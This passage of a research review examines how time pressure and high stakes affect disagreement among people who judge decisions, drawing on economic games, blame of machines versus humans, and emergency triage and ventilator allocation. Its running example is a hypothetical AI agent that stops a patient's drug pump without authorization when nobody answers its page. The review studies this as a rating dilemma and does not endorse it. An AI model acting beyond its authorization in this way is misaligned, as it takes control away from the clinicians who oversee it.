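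In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) concluded that hurry can also add differences between people, which extra time reduces. In their main experiment, 60 people had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to choose between an equal split of $50 each and a proposal that was better for one person and worse for the other. Those who were more generous with 10 seconds did not reliably become more or less generous with 1.5.

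The researchers traced this variation to what people looked at first. Eye-tracking showed that hurried participants tended to look first at their own payoff, but how strongly they did so varied more from person to person than it did without time pressure. Making participants look at the other person's payoff increased generosity, but only under time pressure. With more time, people presumably looked at both amounts anyway. Hurry also made participants slightly less generous on average in the main experiment, but not in either of two repetitions.

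The same thing could happen with descriptions of an AI's actions. One hurried rater may notice that the pump is running at ten times the usual dose and approve of the agent stopping it, while another may notice that nobody authorized the agent to stop it and disapprove. They would disagree because they had read different parts of the case, and some of that disagreement would disappear if both had time to read all of it.

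A larger experiment gave results closer to Chen and Krajbich's, but with very small effects. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson (2025) gave 200 people a short test of how much they cared about others' payoffs, then had each person play one of two games. In the *dictator game*, the participant's choice was final. In the *ultimatum game*, the other person could veto it, leaving both with nothing. Test scores predicted generous choices more strongly under time pressure in both games, as the researchers had expected, but the effect sizes were *r* = 0.019 and 0.027. In the dictator game, the link between test scores and choices rose only from 0.193 to 0.211.

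These participants had to move a mouse over each payoff to see it, so the researchers could tell what they had looked at. In the dictator game, they missed at least one of the two payoffs in about 60% of hurried trials, compared with 6% when they had more time. Hurrying had only a tiny effect on differences between people, even though they made many hurried choices without seeing both payoffs. The effect might have been larger in a less selective sample. The researchers excluded 239 of 439 recruits under rules set in advance, including 61 who gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. Some of those 61 may have been careless, but others may have had the strongest and most stable preferences.

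The situation also affects what people look at first. In *The Games We Play* (Teoh and Hutcherson, 2022), hurried people in the dictator game focused more on their own payoffs and chose more selfishly. In the ultimatum game, where ignoring the other person could cost them money, they paid more attention to the other person's payoff. A situation can thus give hurried people similar priorities, which would tend to make them agree. The layout of a rating task might have the same effect. If every description began with the agent's lack of authority, hurried raters would probably all give it more weight and agree more for a reason unrelated to the merits of the case.

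### Hurried decisions to help

*The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports how much people differed at three levels of time pressure. In the experiment, 150 Chinese students imagined 30 everyday situations in which they could abandon an important task to help someone in danger. One group had no time limit, another had 3 seconds to decide and the third had 1.9 seconds. On average, students chose to help in 34% of the situations with no limit, 62% with the 3-second limit and 69% with the 1.9-second limit. The standard deviations between students were 7.12, 8.40 and 8.52 percentage points, respectively.

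In the drift-diffusion model, a lower threshold can move a person who starts midway between the two choices closer to a 50% chance of helping, but not past it. The rise from 34% to 69% therefore suggests that many students started closer to "help", as if they shared a first impulse to help that they talked themselves out of when they had time to think. The students did not become more alike, though a shared impulse might be expected to have that effect. The standard deviation rose slightly, but with 50 people in each group, an increase of this size could easily be chance.

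The standard deviations are so small that they provide little evidence about stable differences between students. If every student in a group had the same chance of helping in every situation, luck alone would produce standard deviations of about 8.7, 8.8 and 8.5 points over 30 choices. The observed figures are no larger, apart from a trivial difference in the third. Luck would account for somewhat less if some situations attracted more help than others, so students may have differed modestly without the figures showing it. The figures may also be unreliable, because the statistic that Zhang and Huang report for the effect of time pressure does not match their table and would imply standard deviations of about 10 points.

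In a second experiment, the person in danger was a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. Under the strict time limit, the standard deviation for strangers rose from 7.09 to 11.26 points as the average rate of helping rose from 19% to 35%. For friends, it fell from 4.18 to 3.22 as the average rose from 91% to 98%. Much of this is probably because rates have less room to vary when the average is near 0% or 100%. For acquaintances, the standard deviation fell from 8.34 to 6.10 as the average rose from 62% to 75%, and the average moving closer to 100% would explain only part of that fall.

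### Judging what someone else did

Most of the evidence on individual starting points and attention comes from people deciding what to do with their own money. Raters of AI behaviour usually gain nothing from either answer, so they have no payoff of their own to look at first, and a selfish or generous habit may not affect their judgment of whether an agent should stop a pump.

One experiment suggests that the effects of hurry on people's money decisions may not extend to their moral judgments. Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, randomly assigned about 1,500 people to answer under time pressure or after a delay. Hurried participants were more likely to choose equal divisions of money over divisions with a larger total. Participants also judged transactions that many people find repugnant, such as buying and selling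 kidneys for transplant, in which they had no stake. Hurry did not significantly change the average of these judgments. Their spread could still have changed, but the effect on money decisions is not a good reason to expect that it did.

Punishment is somewhat closer to rating another agent, because people are reacting to what someone else did. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had 206 people play a game in which two players earned the most together by cooperating, but each could gain by exploiting the other. After each round, players could punish their partner by paying to take money from them. Time pressure made players who had cooperated less likely to punish partners who had not. In a second experiment, pausing to think made such punishment more likely. But in a third, people punished less when told to think about their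 own interests than when told to think about fairness. More time therefore does not shift judgments in a fixed direction, and raters with different concerns could disagree more when they have longer to think.

Hurried players may have been reluctant to punish because it cost them money. An earlier experiment that Philippsen and colleagues describe gives clearer evidence of noise. People who were given a distracting task punished exploitative partners less, but became more inclined to punish regardless of what the partner had done. If hurry affects raters in the same way, their answers will depend less on the action they are judging. Good and bad actions would then receive more similar ratings, and the intraclass correlation would fall even if raters disagreed about each action no more than before.

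### Deadlines in annotation work

People who label data for AI developers can be under time pressure even without a countdown on the screen. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, points out that a fixed payment per item suits difficult items poorly because they take longer. This gives annotators a reason to rush the cases that most need thought. The review also warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons", whereas long sessions without breaks make answers more variable. In the drift-diffusion model, a deadline increases agreement if raters start out leaning toward the same answer, and makes answers more variable if they start midway between the two options.

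Records of ordinary annotation work are a weak guide to which of these happens. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the speed at which annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets was unrelated to whether they agreed. But the annotators chose their own pace, so they may have gone faster on easy tweets and slower on hard ones, which could hide an effect of speed. Agreement was almost perfect when different annotators labelled the same tweet within a minute of one another (a kappa of 0.98), and 0.33 lower when they did so more than a day apart. The later batches had the longest gaps and the lowest agreement, but academic pressure on the annotators was also increasing at the time, so the gaps may not have been the cause.

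To find out whether a deadline adds occasion noise to ratings of AI actions or strengthens stable differences, researchers would need the same people to judge the same cases at least twice with a time limit and twice without one. No known experiment has done this, even for ordinary moral dilemmas.

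## How people judge an AI that must act in an emergency

The hospital's agent may have only two minutes to act, but the people who judge it can take as long as they like. No known study varies the AI's deadline, alone or together with the stakes, or has people rate an AI agent that acts without approval. Such studies may exist, since research on AI agents is growing quickly. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of how people judge machines and humans that make the same life-and-death decision, surveys of which uses of AI people accept, and experiments on how people judge someone who decides quickly.

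### What a deadline changes

Waiting hurts nobody when the agent has three hours left, but when it has two minutes left, the patient may die because it waited. One rater may think the agent merely allowed that death, while another may think the agent's choice caused it. They may both believe that killing is worse than letting die and still disagree about whether the agent did wrong.

A deadline can also expose a disagreement about permission. Raters may all accept that an agent should ask a human first, but some may take this to mean "ask if you can" and others "do nothing until someone agrees". Both groups would want the agent to keep paging people if it had three hours left, but if it had two minutes left and no answer, the first group would let it act and the second would not.

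Raters must also guess whether the agent is right about the pump. Suppose two raters value the patient's life equally and think wrongly stopping the pump is as bad as wrongly leaving it on. Rater A puts the chance of an error at 70% and rater B puts it at 30%. If the agent must choose at once, A wants it to stop the pump and B wants it to leave the pump running. Each accepts what they believe is a 30% risk of a fatal mistake.

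Now suppose the agent can keep paging and has to guess only if nobody answers before the deadline. If there is a 95% chance that a clinician who knows the right dose will answer within three hours, the risk falls to 5% of 30%, or 1.5%, so both raters prefer paging. If there is only a 5% chance of an answer within two minutes, the risk falls only to 28.5%, and when nobody answers, the raters want the agent to do opposite things.

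Let *h* be the harm of leaving an error running and *c* the harm of stopping a deliberate dose. A rater who considers only these two harms favours stopping the pump when the chance of an error is above *c*/(*c* + *h*). Increasing both harms by the same factor doesn't change this threshold. A shorter deadline can still make raters A and B disagree, because it removes the option they agreed on.

### Machines and humans in the same dilemma

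People may be less tolerant of inaction from a machine than from a human. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), used a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting sacrifices one person to save them. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. This happened only when the robot looked mechanical. The result compares averages, so it does not show that people disagree more about robots. But people might disagree more about an AI with no appearance, such as one that runs in a hospital's computers, because they may picture it differently.

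People who want an AI to act in an emergency do not necessarily want it to save the most lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same. Raters of the pump agent might also care about who was at fault, as well as how many people were in danger.

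It is less clear how the amount of harm affects judgments of machines. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomized experiments as evidence that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, judgments of an AI might depend heavily on the stakes. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), however, people blamed a robot less when its action led to harm than when it did not. They tended to blame humans more when harm occurred, at least when the human had not known about the risk.

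People may also judge humans and machines alike. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents more for breaking a norm, and found no difference in this effect between humans and machines. When a human and a machine were both involved, blaming one more meant blaming the other less. In the pump example, raters who hold the absent clinician responsible might therefore blame the AI less, whatever it did.

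In the best-known study of machines in emergencies, the Moral Machine experiment (2018), people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The number of lives at stake varied, but the car never had time to stop, so the results cannot show how urgency affects people's judgments. The experiment also did not include questions about what a human driver should do.

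### A time-sensitive operation

One experiment is quite similar to the pump example. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray told participants about Jason, a child with a spinal injury that will probably leave him paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him. The operation is time-sensitive, and nobody can reach his parents. Some participants were told that a doctor decided to operate, and others that a computer system called HealthComp did. Jason died in both versions.

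The 226 participants included in the analysis rated from 1 to 5 whether the doctor or the computer should make such decisions. The average was 2.81 for the doctor and 1.91 for the computer. Bigman and Gray ran similar experiments on driving, parole and a drone strike, and published the standard deviations. The last two columns of the table compare each standard deviation with the largest possible at that mean.

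| Decision | Machine: mean (SD) | Human: mean (SD) | Machine: share of maximum SD | Human: share of maximum SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving, no outcome given** | 2.80 (1.13) | 4.33 (0.74) | 57% | 50% |
| **Parole, no outcome given** | 1.80 (1.06) | 3.42 (0.95) | 66% | 49% |
| **Operation, child dies** | 1.91 (1.04) | 2.81 (1.24) | 62% | 62% |
| **Drone strike, four children die** | 1.69 (0.90) | 2.97 (1.26) | 60% | 63% |

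People disagreed more about the machine than about the human in the driving and parole cases. In the other two, the standard deviation was smaller for the machine, but only because its average rating was closer to the bottom of the scale. Relative to the maximum possible at each average, the spread was about the same for both. People may have disagreed more about the machine in the driving and parole cases because participants who did not know the outcome had to guess how well it would decide, and guessed differently. This explanation is speculative, since the cases differed in other ways too.

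The operation was urgent in every version, so the experiment does not show whether urgency changed people's willingness to let a computer decide. HealthComp had an advantage over the pump agent because someone had put it in charge of the decision. But the story described it as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the doctor as compassionate. That wording probably did not cause the aversion, since Bigman and Gray got nearly the same results when they repeated the drone experiment without it.

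They also found that people were more willing to accept a machine that only advised a human. The pump agent cannot act as an adviser when nobody answers its page. Telling people that a machine was more expert than a human also made them more accepting, but only when the advantage was especially obvious.

### What acceptability surveys can show

Surveys about AI in general suggest that people come close to consensus on the most serious decisions. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 of the 100 items, so about 70 people rated each one. Allowing an AI to make decisions about launching nuclear bombs had the lowest average rating, 1.31.

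The paper gives no standard deviation for this item, but the item's average means it cannot be above 1.33. The average also means that at least 69% of respondents answered 1 and at most about 10% answered 4 or higher. A typical item has a standard deviation of roughly 1.5, estimated from the paper's averages and its intraclass correlation of 0.367. Respondents therefore disagreed less than usual about nuclear weapons, although some who chose 1 may have objected much more strongly than others.

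Ratings averaged 3.75 for using AI to triage patients in emergency departments and 4.41 for using it to coordinate the response to natural disasters. These averages are near the middle of the scale, so they reveal little about the spread, but they do suggest that people don't reject AI in emergencies as such. People were much more opposed to robots performing surgery without a human doctor present (1.90) and planes flying without human pilots (1.94). They may dislike the absence of a human, which also makes the pump case difficult.

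All these ratings are of people's decisions to use AI, not of an AI's actions. Someone who would never give an AI control of infusion pumps might still think that an AI that already controls them should stop a lethal dose.

To study why people disagree, Eriksson and colleagues also compared respondents who found a given use acceptable with those who found it unacceptable. Across the 100 items, the two groups' views of which uses were risky correlated at 0.69, but their views of which were beneficial correlated at only 0.20. So people who disagree about an AI may largely agree about its risks but differ over its benefits. In the pump example, they might differ over how likely the agent is to be right. However, some respondents may have ticked "benefit" because they already approved of the use.

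A smaller survey did report standard deviations. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems and how confident they were in their answers, then combined the two into a score from −5 (a confident no) to 5 (a confident yes). Among health uses, scores varied more for an AI that gives medical advice (standard deviation 3.80), which the researchers had classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, than for one that plans meals (2.16).

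Disagreement may have been greater about the higher-stakes system only because opinion was closer to an even split, not because the stakes were higher. The averages imply that about 93% of participants wanted the meal planner and 67% wanted the medical adviser, so two randomly chosen participants would disagree about the meal planner 13% of the time and about the medical adviser 44% of the time. The most divisive system was an AI telemarketer, with a standard deviation of 4.08, although the stakes of a sales call are much lower than those of medical advice.

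Mun and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. The most common answers, in 53% of responses, were about how the system worked, including how often it made mistakes. One participant would have turned against the medical adviser if it often failed to diagnose correctly. Raters might also disagree less about the pump agent if they knew how often its alarms were right.

### Applying a rule or making a decision

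People's views of an AI also depend on whether they think it is following a moral rule or making a moral choice. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. In one version, the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them. In the other, it needed someone to decide what the standards should be. Participants used a slider to show whether they thought a human (0) or an AI (100) would lead to more ethical outcomes.

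The average was 46.89 for applying the rules and 34.47 for making them. The standard deviations were 38.38 and 34.85. Answers spread evenly along the slider would have given a standard deviation of about 29, so many people must have chosen positions near the ends. Many participants strongly preferred either the human or the AI for applying the rules, even though the average of 46.89 was close to indifference. The standard deviation was 77% of the maximum possible at that mean for applying the rules, and 73% for making them. Limiting the AI to applying the rules therefore made it more popular but did not reduce disagreement.

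Participants' explanations differed between the two roles. In the rule-applying version, 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% in the rule-making version. More participants said that moral matters need a human when the agent had to make the rules (52% against 33%). The clothing company scenario probably encouraged the point about motives, because it said that the company could profit by cheating. Unlike that scenario, the pump example involves an emergency and no temptation to cheat for profit.

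If the hospital has set a maximum dose, an AI agent that stops a patient's drug pump to enforce it is applying a rule. But the agent must also decide whether the patient is an exception and whether to act without permission. Raters who see the agent as a safety device may judge it more favourably than those who see it as making a doctor's decision, even if they would all accept an AI as a safety device and object to one making a doctor's decision.

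### What people infer from a quick decision

Emergencies force quick decisions, and the speed of a decision can affect how people judge whoever made it. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) had 119 people read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do, and the other decided only after long thought. Participants judged the quick man's character to be better than the other's when both handed the wallet in, and worse when both kept the money.

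In a second experiment, 553 students read about a mother whose rich employer, a man she had reason to distrust, offered to triple her salary if he could adopt her son. She took either three seconds or three days to answer. Students judged her more harshly for accepting quickly than for accepting slowly. They judged her slightly better for refusing quickly, but that difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.09). They apparently took a quick answer to mean that she was certain, and so had no mixed motives.

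A quick decision could widen disagreement about an AI by making people's judgments of it more extreme. Suppose half the raters think stopping the pump is right and give a slow, careful agent a 5 out of 7, while the other half think it is wrong and give the agent a 3. If a quick decision makes each group's judgment one point more extreme, the scores become 6 and 2, and the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, even though the raters disagree about the act no more than before.

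Critcher and colleagues published standard deviations for judgments of quick and slow decisions, though they did not test whether speed changed the spread. They adapted a story from an earlier study, in which a hospital director must choose between paying for a sick child's transplant and buying equipment. The earlier study had found that people judged the director more harshly for deliberating longer, whatever the decision. In the new version, participants compared a quick director with a slow one. When both let the child die, the quick director's average character rating was lower (5.19 against 6.13), and the standard deviation was larger (2.01 against 1.63). When both saved the child, the quick director was rated slightly higher, and the standard deviations were almost identical (1.35 and 1.37). In another version, each participant read about only one director, who let the child die, and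 the standard deviations were again similar (1.96 for quick and 1.93 for slow).

These results may not carry over to emergencies. The people in the stories chose how long to take, and the researchers note that their account does not cover decisions that people are forced to make quickly. Observers might excuse a forced decision or find it especially revealing. The researchers also assume that observers can tell which choice is moral, so they make no prediction about true dilemmas, and the high-stakes pump case may be one. Speed may also mean less when a machine decides, because a rater who knows that software often answers within seconds, however hard the question, has little reason to take a quick decision as a sign of certainty.

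## How medical triage handles disagreement when lives and minutes count

Emergency departments cannot wait for everyone to agree before deciding whom to treat first. Nurses rank patients within minutes of their arrival, and researchers have measured how often different nurses give the same patient the same rank. These judgments involve real urgency and harm, but they are made by trained people who follow a written scale, and they are about patients rather than the actions of an AI.

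### One patient on a triage scale

About 94% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels, from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. A nurse assigns a level by answering up to four questions. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the example of a 45-year-old whose lower left leg became painful and swollen two days ago, after a 12-hour car trip.

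1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient goes to level 1. This patient does not.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? Any of these means level 2. The nurse finds none of them here.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? Patients who need none go to level 5, those who need one go to level 4, and those who need two or more go to level 3. This patient needs blood tests and a scan of the leg's blood vessels, which makes two.
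4. Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider. This patient's vital signs are normal, so the level stays at 3. If the patient's heart had been racing, a clot from the leg might have reached the lungs, and the nurse could have raised the level to 2.

The second question is especially hard because the nurse has to predict whether someone who looks stable will get worse. The handbook cites research in which nurses were about 43% accurate at this.

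### How closely triage nurses agree

*Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* (Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues, 2020) combined 13 studies of triage for children. Average agreement was 0.727, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.810 for the Emergency Severity Index, 0.755 for the Manchester scale, 0.571 for the Canadian scale and 0.25 for the Australian scale. Few studies covered any scale other than the Emergency Severity Index.

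Most of these studies used weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that this overstates agreement, since a one-level mistake can endanger a critically ill patient. Without the partial credit, average agreement was 0.689 instead of 0.736.

Nurses and doctors agreed about as well on real patients (0.709) as on written cases (0.740). The pressures of a working emergency department may therefore not increase disagreement much, although the two groups of studies differed in other ways.

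A newer study found less agreement. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2026), 34 Swedish ambulance nurses judged 30 written cases on a four-level scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, and it fell to 0.47 when the researchers reduced the levels to urgent and non-urgent. The nurses were unanimous about three cases but used all four levels for each of nine others. Neither experience nor specialist education explained the differences. Agreement varied most when symptoms were vague and vital signs were close to normal. The nurses still agreed much more than the three psychiatrists who rated chatbots' replies.

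Nurses can also agree on the wrong urgency level. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals and estimated that staff had assigned the wrong level in about a third of them. Triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients. Some errors may come from shared bias, which would leave agreement high. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a study of veterans' hospitals in which Black patients received less urgent levels than white patients.

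### Whether nurses agree most about the sickest patients

If grave cases leave less to argue about, agreement should be highest at level 1. *Literature Review on the Australasian Triage Scale (ATS)* (Forero and Nugus, 2011) concluded that the two most urgent categories were more reliable than the other three, but four studies that give figures for each level show no consistent pattern.

In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues compared 69 Swiss nurses' answers to 30 written cases with the answers in the handbook. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, reports results from an Australian study of 31 nurses and ten cases. *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria* compares two nurses' ratings of 20,540 records from a Chinese hospital.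 In *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use*, an expert panel checked the levels that nurses had assigned in a hospital in Botswana. The scales used in the Chinese and Botswanan hospitals have only four levels.

| Study | Measure | Level 1 (most urgent) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland** | Match with handbook | 43% | 48% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
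| **Australia** | Percentage agreement | 60% | 58% | 79% | 55% | 39% |
| **China** | Match between two nurses | 13% | 32% | 78% | 99% | – |
| **Botswana** | Kappa, nurses and experts | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

Only the Botswanan figures are higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle, and the level 1 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.9. In the other three studies, the figure for level 1 was lower than the one for level 3. This is surprising, because a nurse can misjudge a level 1 patient in only one direction.

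The Swiss figures measure accuracy, which can be low even when nurses agree. In one level 1 case, a patient with chronic lung disease had shortness of breath and fever, and only one of the 69 nurses chose level 1. If the other 68 all chose level 2, two nurses drawn at random would disagree about 3% of the time. Across all 30 cases, alpha was 0.78, although the nurses got only 60% of the answers right.

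Some of the errors probably came from a lack of practice with the scale. The two hospitals with regular refresher training got 54% and 52% of answers right at level 1, compared with 14% and 35% at the other two. The hospitals did not differ significantly at levels 2 to 4.

The Chinese figures may be low at level 1 partly because such patients are rare. Suppose two nurses rate 10,000 patients and both put the same 100 in level 1, but one also puts 2% of the rest there. They agree on about 98% of all patients, but on only about 34% of those either nurse put in level 1. One of the Chinese nurses also seems to have used the top level differently from everyone else, matching an expert team's ratings at level 1 only 16% of the time, compared with 68% for the other nurse. If grave actions by an AI are rare, measured agreement about them could also be low partly because of that rarity.

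Triage levels also combine stakes with urgency. Forero and Nugus define urgency as how soon a patient needs to be seen and severity as how far the illness has damaged the body, and they note that a severely ill patient may be able to wait. A patient who needs help breathing is severely ill and also needs care urgently, so we can't tell from agreement at level 1 which of the two matters. How clear the signs are may matter more than either, since the Swedish nurses' agreement varied most when the signs were vague.

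### Agreeing on the facts but not on who comes first

The nurses in these studies judged how urgently each patient needed care. They did not have to decide what makes one patient's claim stronger than another's, because the scale already ranked patients by urgency. This ranking works well when everyone will eventually be treated, but when there are too few ventilators, the sickest patient may be the least likely to benefit from one.

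Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that no medical criteria for allocation are free of values. Medicine can estimate a patient's chance of survival, but it cannot determine how much that chance should count. They assess eight principles:

- A lottery and first come, first served are meant to treat people equally.
- Treating the sickest first and treating the youngest first favour the worst off, who are either those in the worst condition now or those who have had the least life.
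- Saving the most lives and saving the most years of life aim at the greatest total benefit.
- Instrumental value gives priority to people who will help others, such as vaccine workers, and reciprocity rewards people who have already done so, such as organ donors.

An invented example shows how these principles can divide people who agree on every medical fact. Three patients need the only free ventilator.

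| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| **Order of arrival** | First | Second | Third |
| **Chance of survival without it** | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| **Chance of survival with it** | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| **Further years if they survive** | 10 | 40 | 15 |

Patient A arrived first and would also have priority if the aim were to save the most lives, because the ventilator raises A's chance of survival by 60 percentage points. Patient B is the sickest and would gain the most years on average (40% of 40, or 16, against 6 for A and 4.5 for C). Patient C is the youngest, and a lottery could choose any of them. More accurate medical information would not settle who should get the ventilator.

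Persad and colleagues reject two of the most familiar principles. First come, first served requires little information and spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. But it favours people with money and connections, who hear about treatments sooner and can travel faster. Treating the sickest first doesn't account for how much the treatment will help, or for people who are healthier now but will become just as sick later.

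They consider most of the other principles incomplete rather than wrong. A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, but it gives someone who could gain four months the same chance as someone who could gain 40 years. Treating the youngest first would put a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old, which they think is a mistake. Saving the most lives can conflict with saving the most years. Saving one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead would save more years than saving three 70-year-olds with ten each, but fewer lives.

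The complete lives system, proposed by Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a full life. It also takes account of prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in some emergencies, usefulness to others. They acknowledge that people disagree about which principles to include and how to balance them, so combining principles does not remove the dispute.

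### What people wanted during the pandemic

When COVID-19 made ventilator allocation a practical question, several research groups surveyed clinicians and the public. Ghamari, Abbasi-Kangevari and colleagues (2022), in *Priorities Towards Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked Iranian medical specialists whether various groups should have high, equal or low priority. Of the 35 specialists whose answers they analysed, 89% would give high priority to pregnant women and 77% to mothers of young children. Two randomly chosen specialists would therefore disagree about pregnant women roughly 20% of the time, and about mothers between 35% and 38% of the time.

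Members of the British public also thought family responsibilities mattered. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, 525 people named the features they thought should and should not count. They most often named age, general health, the prospect of recovery, having dependants and the severity of symptoms as relevant.

Specialists in Iran and members of the public in Britain both gave some weight to a patient's role in the family. But giving parents priority is controversial. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle favoured parents and churchgoers when allocating scarce dialysis machines, and critics objected that the committees were imposing conventional values. The features on the British list can also conflict. In the ventilator example, age favours patient C, severity favours B, and the prospect of recovery favours A. People may agree that all three features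 matter and still disagree about each patient's priority, because they weigh the features differently.

In *Race and resource allocation*, Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022) asked 2,580 adults to allocate ventilators or vaccines in invented cases. Participants' own race was associated with their ventilator decisions in the UK but not in the US.

These surveys show that people can remain divided when lives are at stake. They cannot establish whether the stakes increased disagreement, because none of them compares answers about ventilators with answers about something less serious.

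### Rules in advance and a separate decision-maker

Many emergency plans set the principles for allocating ventilators in advance, because hospitals cannot debate them each time a ventilator becomes free. New York State's detailed 2015 guidelines, for example, aim mainly to save the most lives, defined as short-term survival.

Under the New York guidelines, the doctor treating the patient supplies the medical facts, but a triage officer or committee decides who gets a ventilator. They use an organ failure score called SOFA, which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. Patients with up to 7 points generally have the highest priority, those with 8 to 11 come next, and those with more than 11 do not get a ventilator while others need it. If there are too few ventilators for patients in the same category, the guidelines call for random selection. The officer reassesses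 patients after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who is not improving may lose the ventilator to someone else.

Separating the two roles spares doctors from choosing between their own patient and a stranger, and makes a patient's chances depend less on how forcefully their doctor argues for them. The guidelines allow limited appeals over procedural mistakes and later review of past decisions. A family can therefore challenge a wrongly calculated score, but cannot reopen the choice of principle while other patients are waiting.

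Having a single triage officer makes decisions within a hospital more consistent, but it doesn't create agreement, since another officer might have chosen a different patient. Detailed rules shift some influence from the officer to whoever wrote the rules.

### Objections to triage protocols

Disability organisations filed complaints with the US Department of Health and Human Services in March 2020 about several states' plans for rationing care. Alabama's plan, from 2010, listed people with severe intellectual disabilities among those unlikely to receive a ventilator. The state agreed to withdraw the plan in April 2020. Tennessee later revised its plan so that hospitals would not use a patient's long-term life expectancy to decide who got treatment.

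A rule that does not mention disability can also discriminate. Part of the SOFA score depends on how well patients speak, because confusion or silence can be a sign of brain failure. Someone who has never been able to speak can receive 2 points even when their brain is working as it always has. If their other organs add 6 points, their total is 8, and they drop from New York's highest-priority category to the next one.

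Defenders of protocols can reply that assessors should compare each patient's condition with what is usual for that patient, which removes the extra points. This does not answer the broader objection that disabled people may have a lower chance of survival because they received worse care in the past. A rule based only on survival would still disadvantage them. People who want to save the most lives may accept that result, but people who put the worst off first may reject it, so part of the dispute is again about principles.

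Another objection is that protocols conceal disagreement, but leaving each doctor to decide would conceal more of it. Like the clinicians who used a shared form to rate chatbots, two nurses may apply a scale in the same way even if one thinks the youngest should come first and the other prefers a lottery. If each doctor decided alone, though, nobody outside the room would know which principle the doctor had used. Disability organisations could challenge Alabama's rule because the state had written it down.

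Staff may also ignore a protocol when it matters most, or never be told to use it. New York did not formally put its guidelines into effect in spring 2020, although its hospitals were among the hardest hit in the country. When Hurricane Katrina cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans in 2005, doctors improvised a plan that evacuated patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last, even though such an order only means that a patient does not want to be revived if their heart stops.

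Even routine crowding can lead staff to depart from the rules. The Emergency Nurses Association describes nurses who base a patient's triage level on whether a bed is free, and colleagues who press them to assign a less urgent level. In response, the association removed two questions from the second step of its scale so that nurses would consider only the patient's condition. Simpler rules and regular practice may also help in disasters, but they can't ensure that officials activate a plan.

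The Swedish scale lets nurses raise a patient's level if they think the score understates the danger. Nurses did so in 25 of the 30 cases, and the share who did ranged from 6% to 74% across those cases. Yet alpha was nearly the same with these changes (0.602) as without them (0.621). Letting nurses use their judgment therefore added little to the overall disagreement, much of which was already present in how they applied the scale.

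### Aligning an AI with one decision-maker

In the Moment, a research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 2022, assumes that trusted experts may disagree about military triage and that some cases have no right answer. This leaves no single answer key for testing an AI's choices, so the programme studies whether an AI can decide as a particular kind of person would, and whether people would then be willing to delegate decisions to it.

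*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced 62 triage scenarios. It used earlier research and interviews with triage experts to choose traits that affect decisions and trust, such as risk aversion. Each scenario offers several choices that show a high or low level of a trait. The AI receives a target level and passes if it picks the matching choice, so the same scenario has different correct answers for different decision-makers.

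The scenarios cover six traits:

- protocol focus, or how closely someone follows established procedure;
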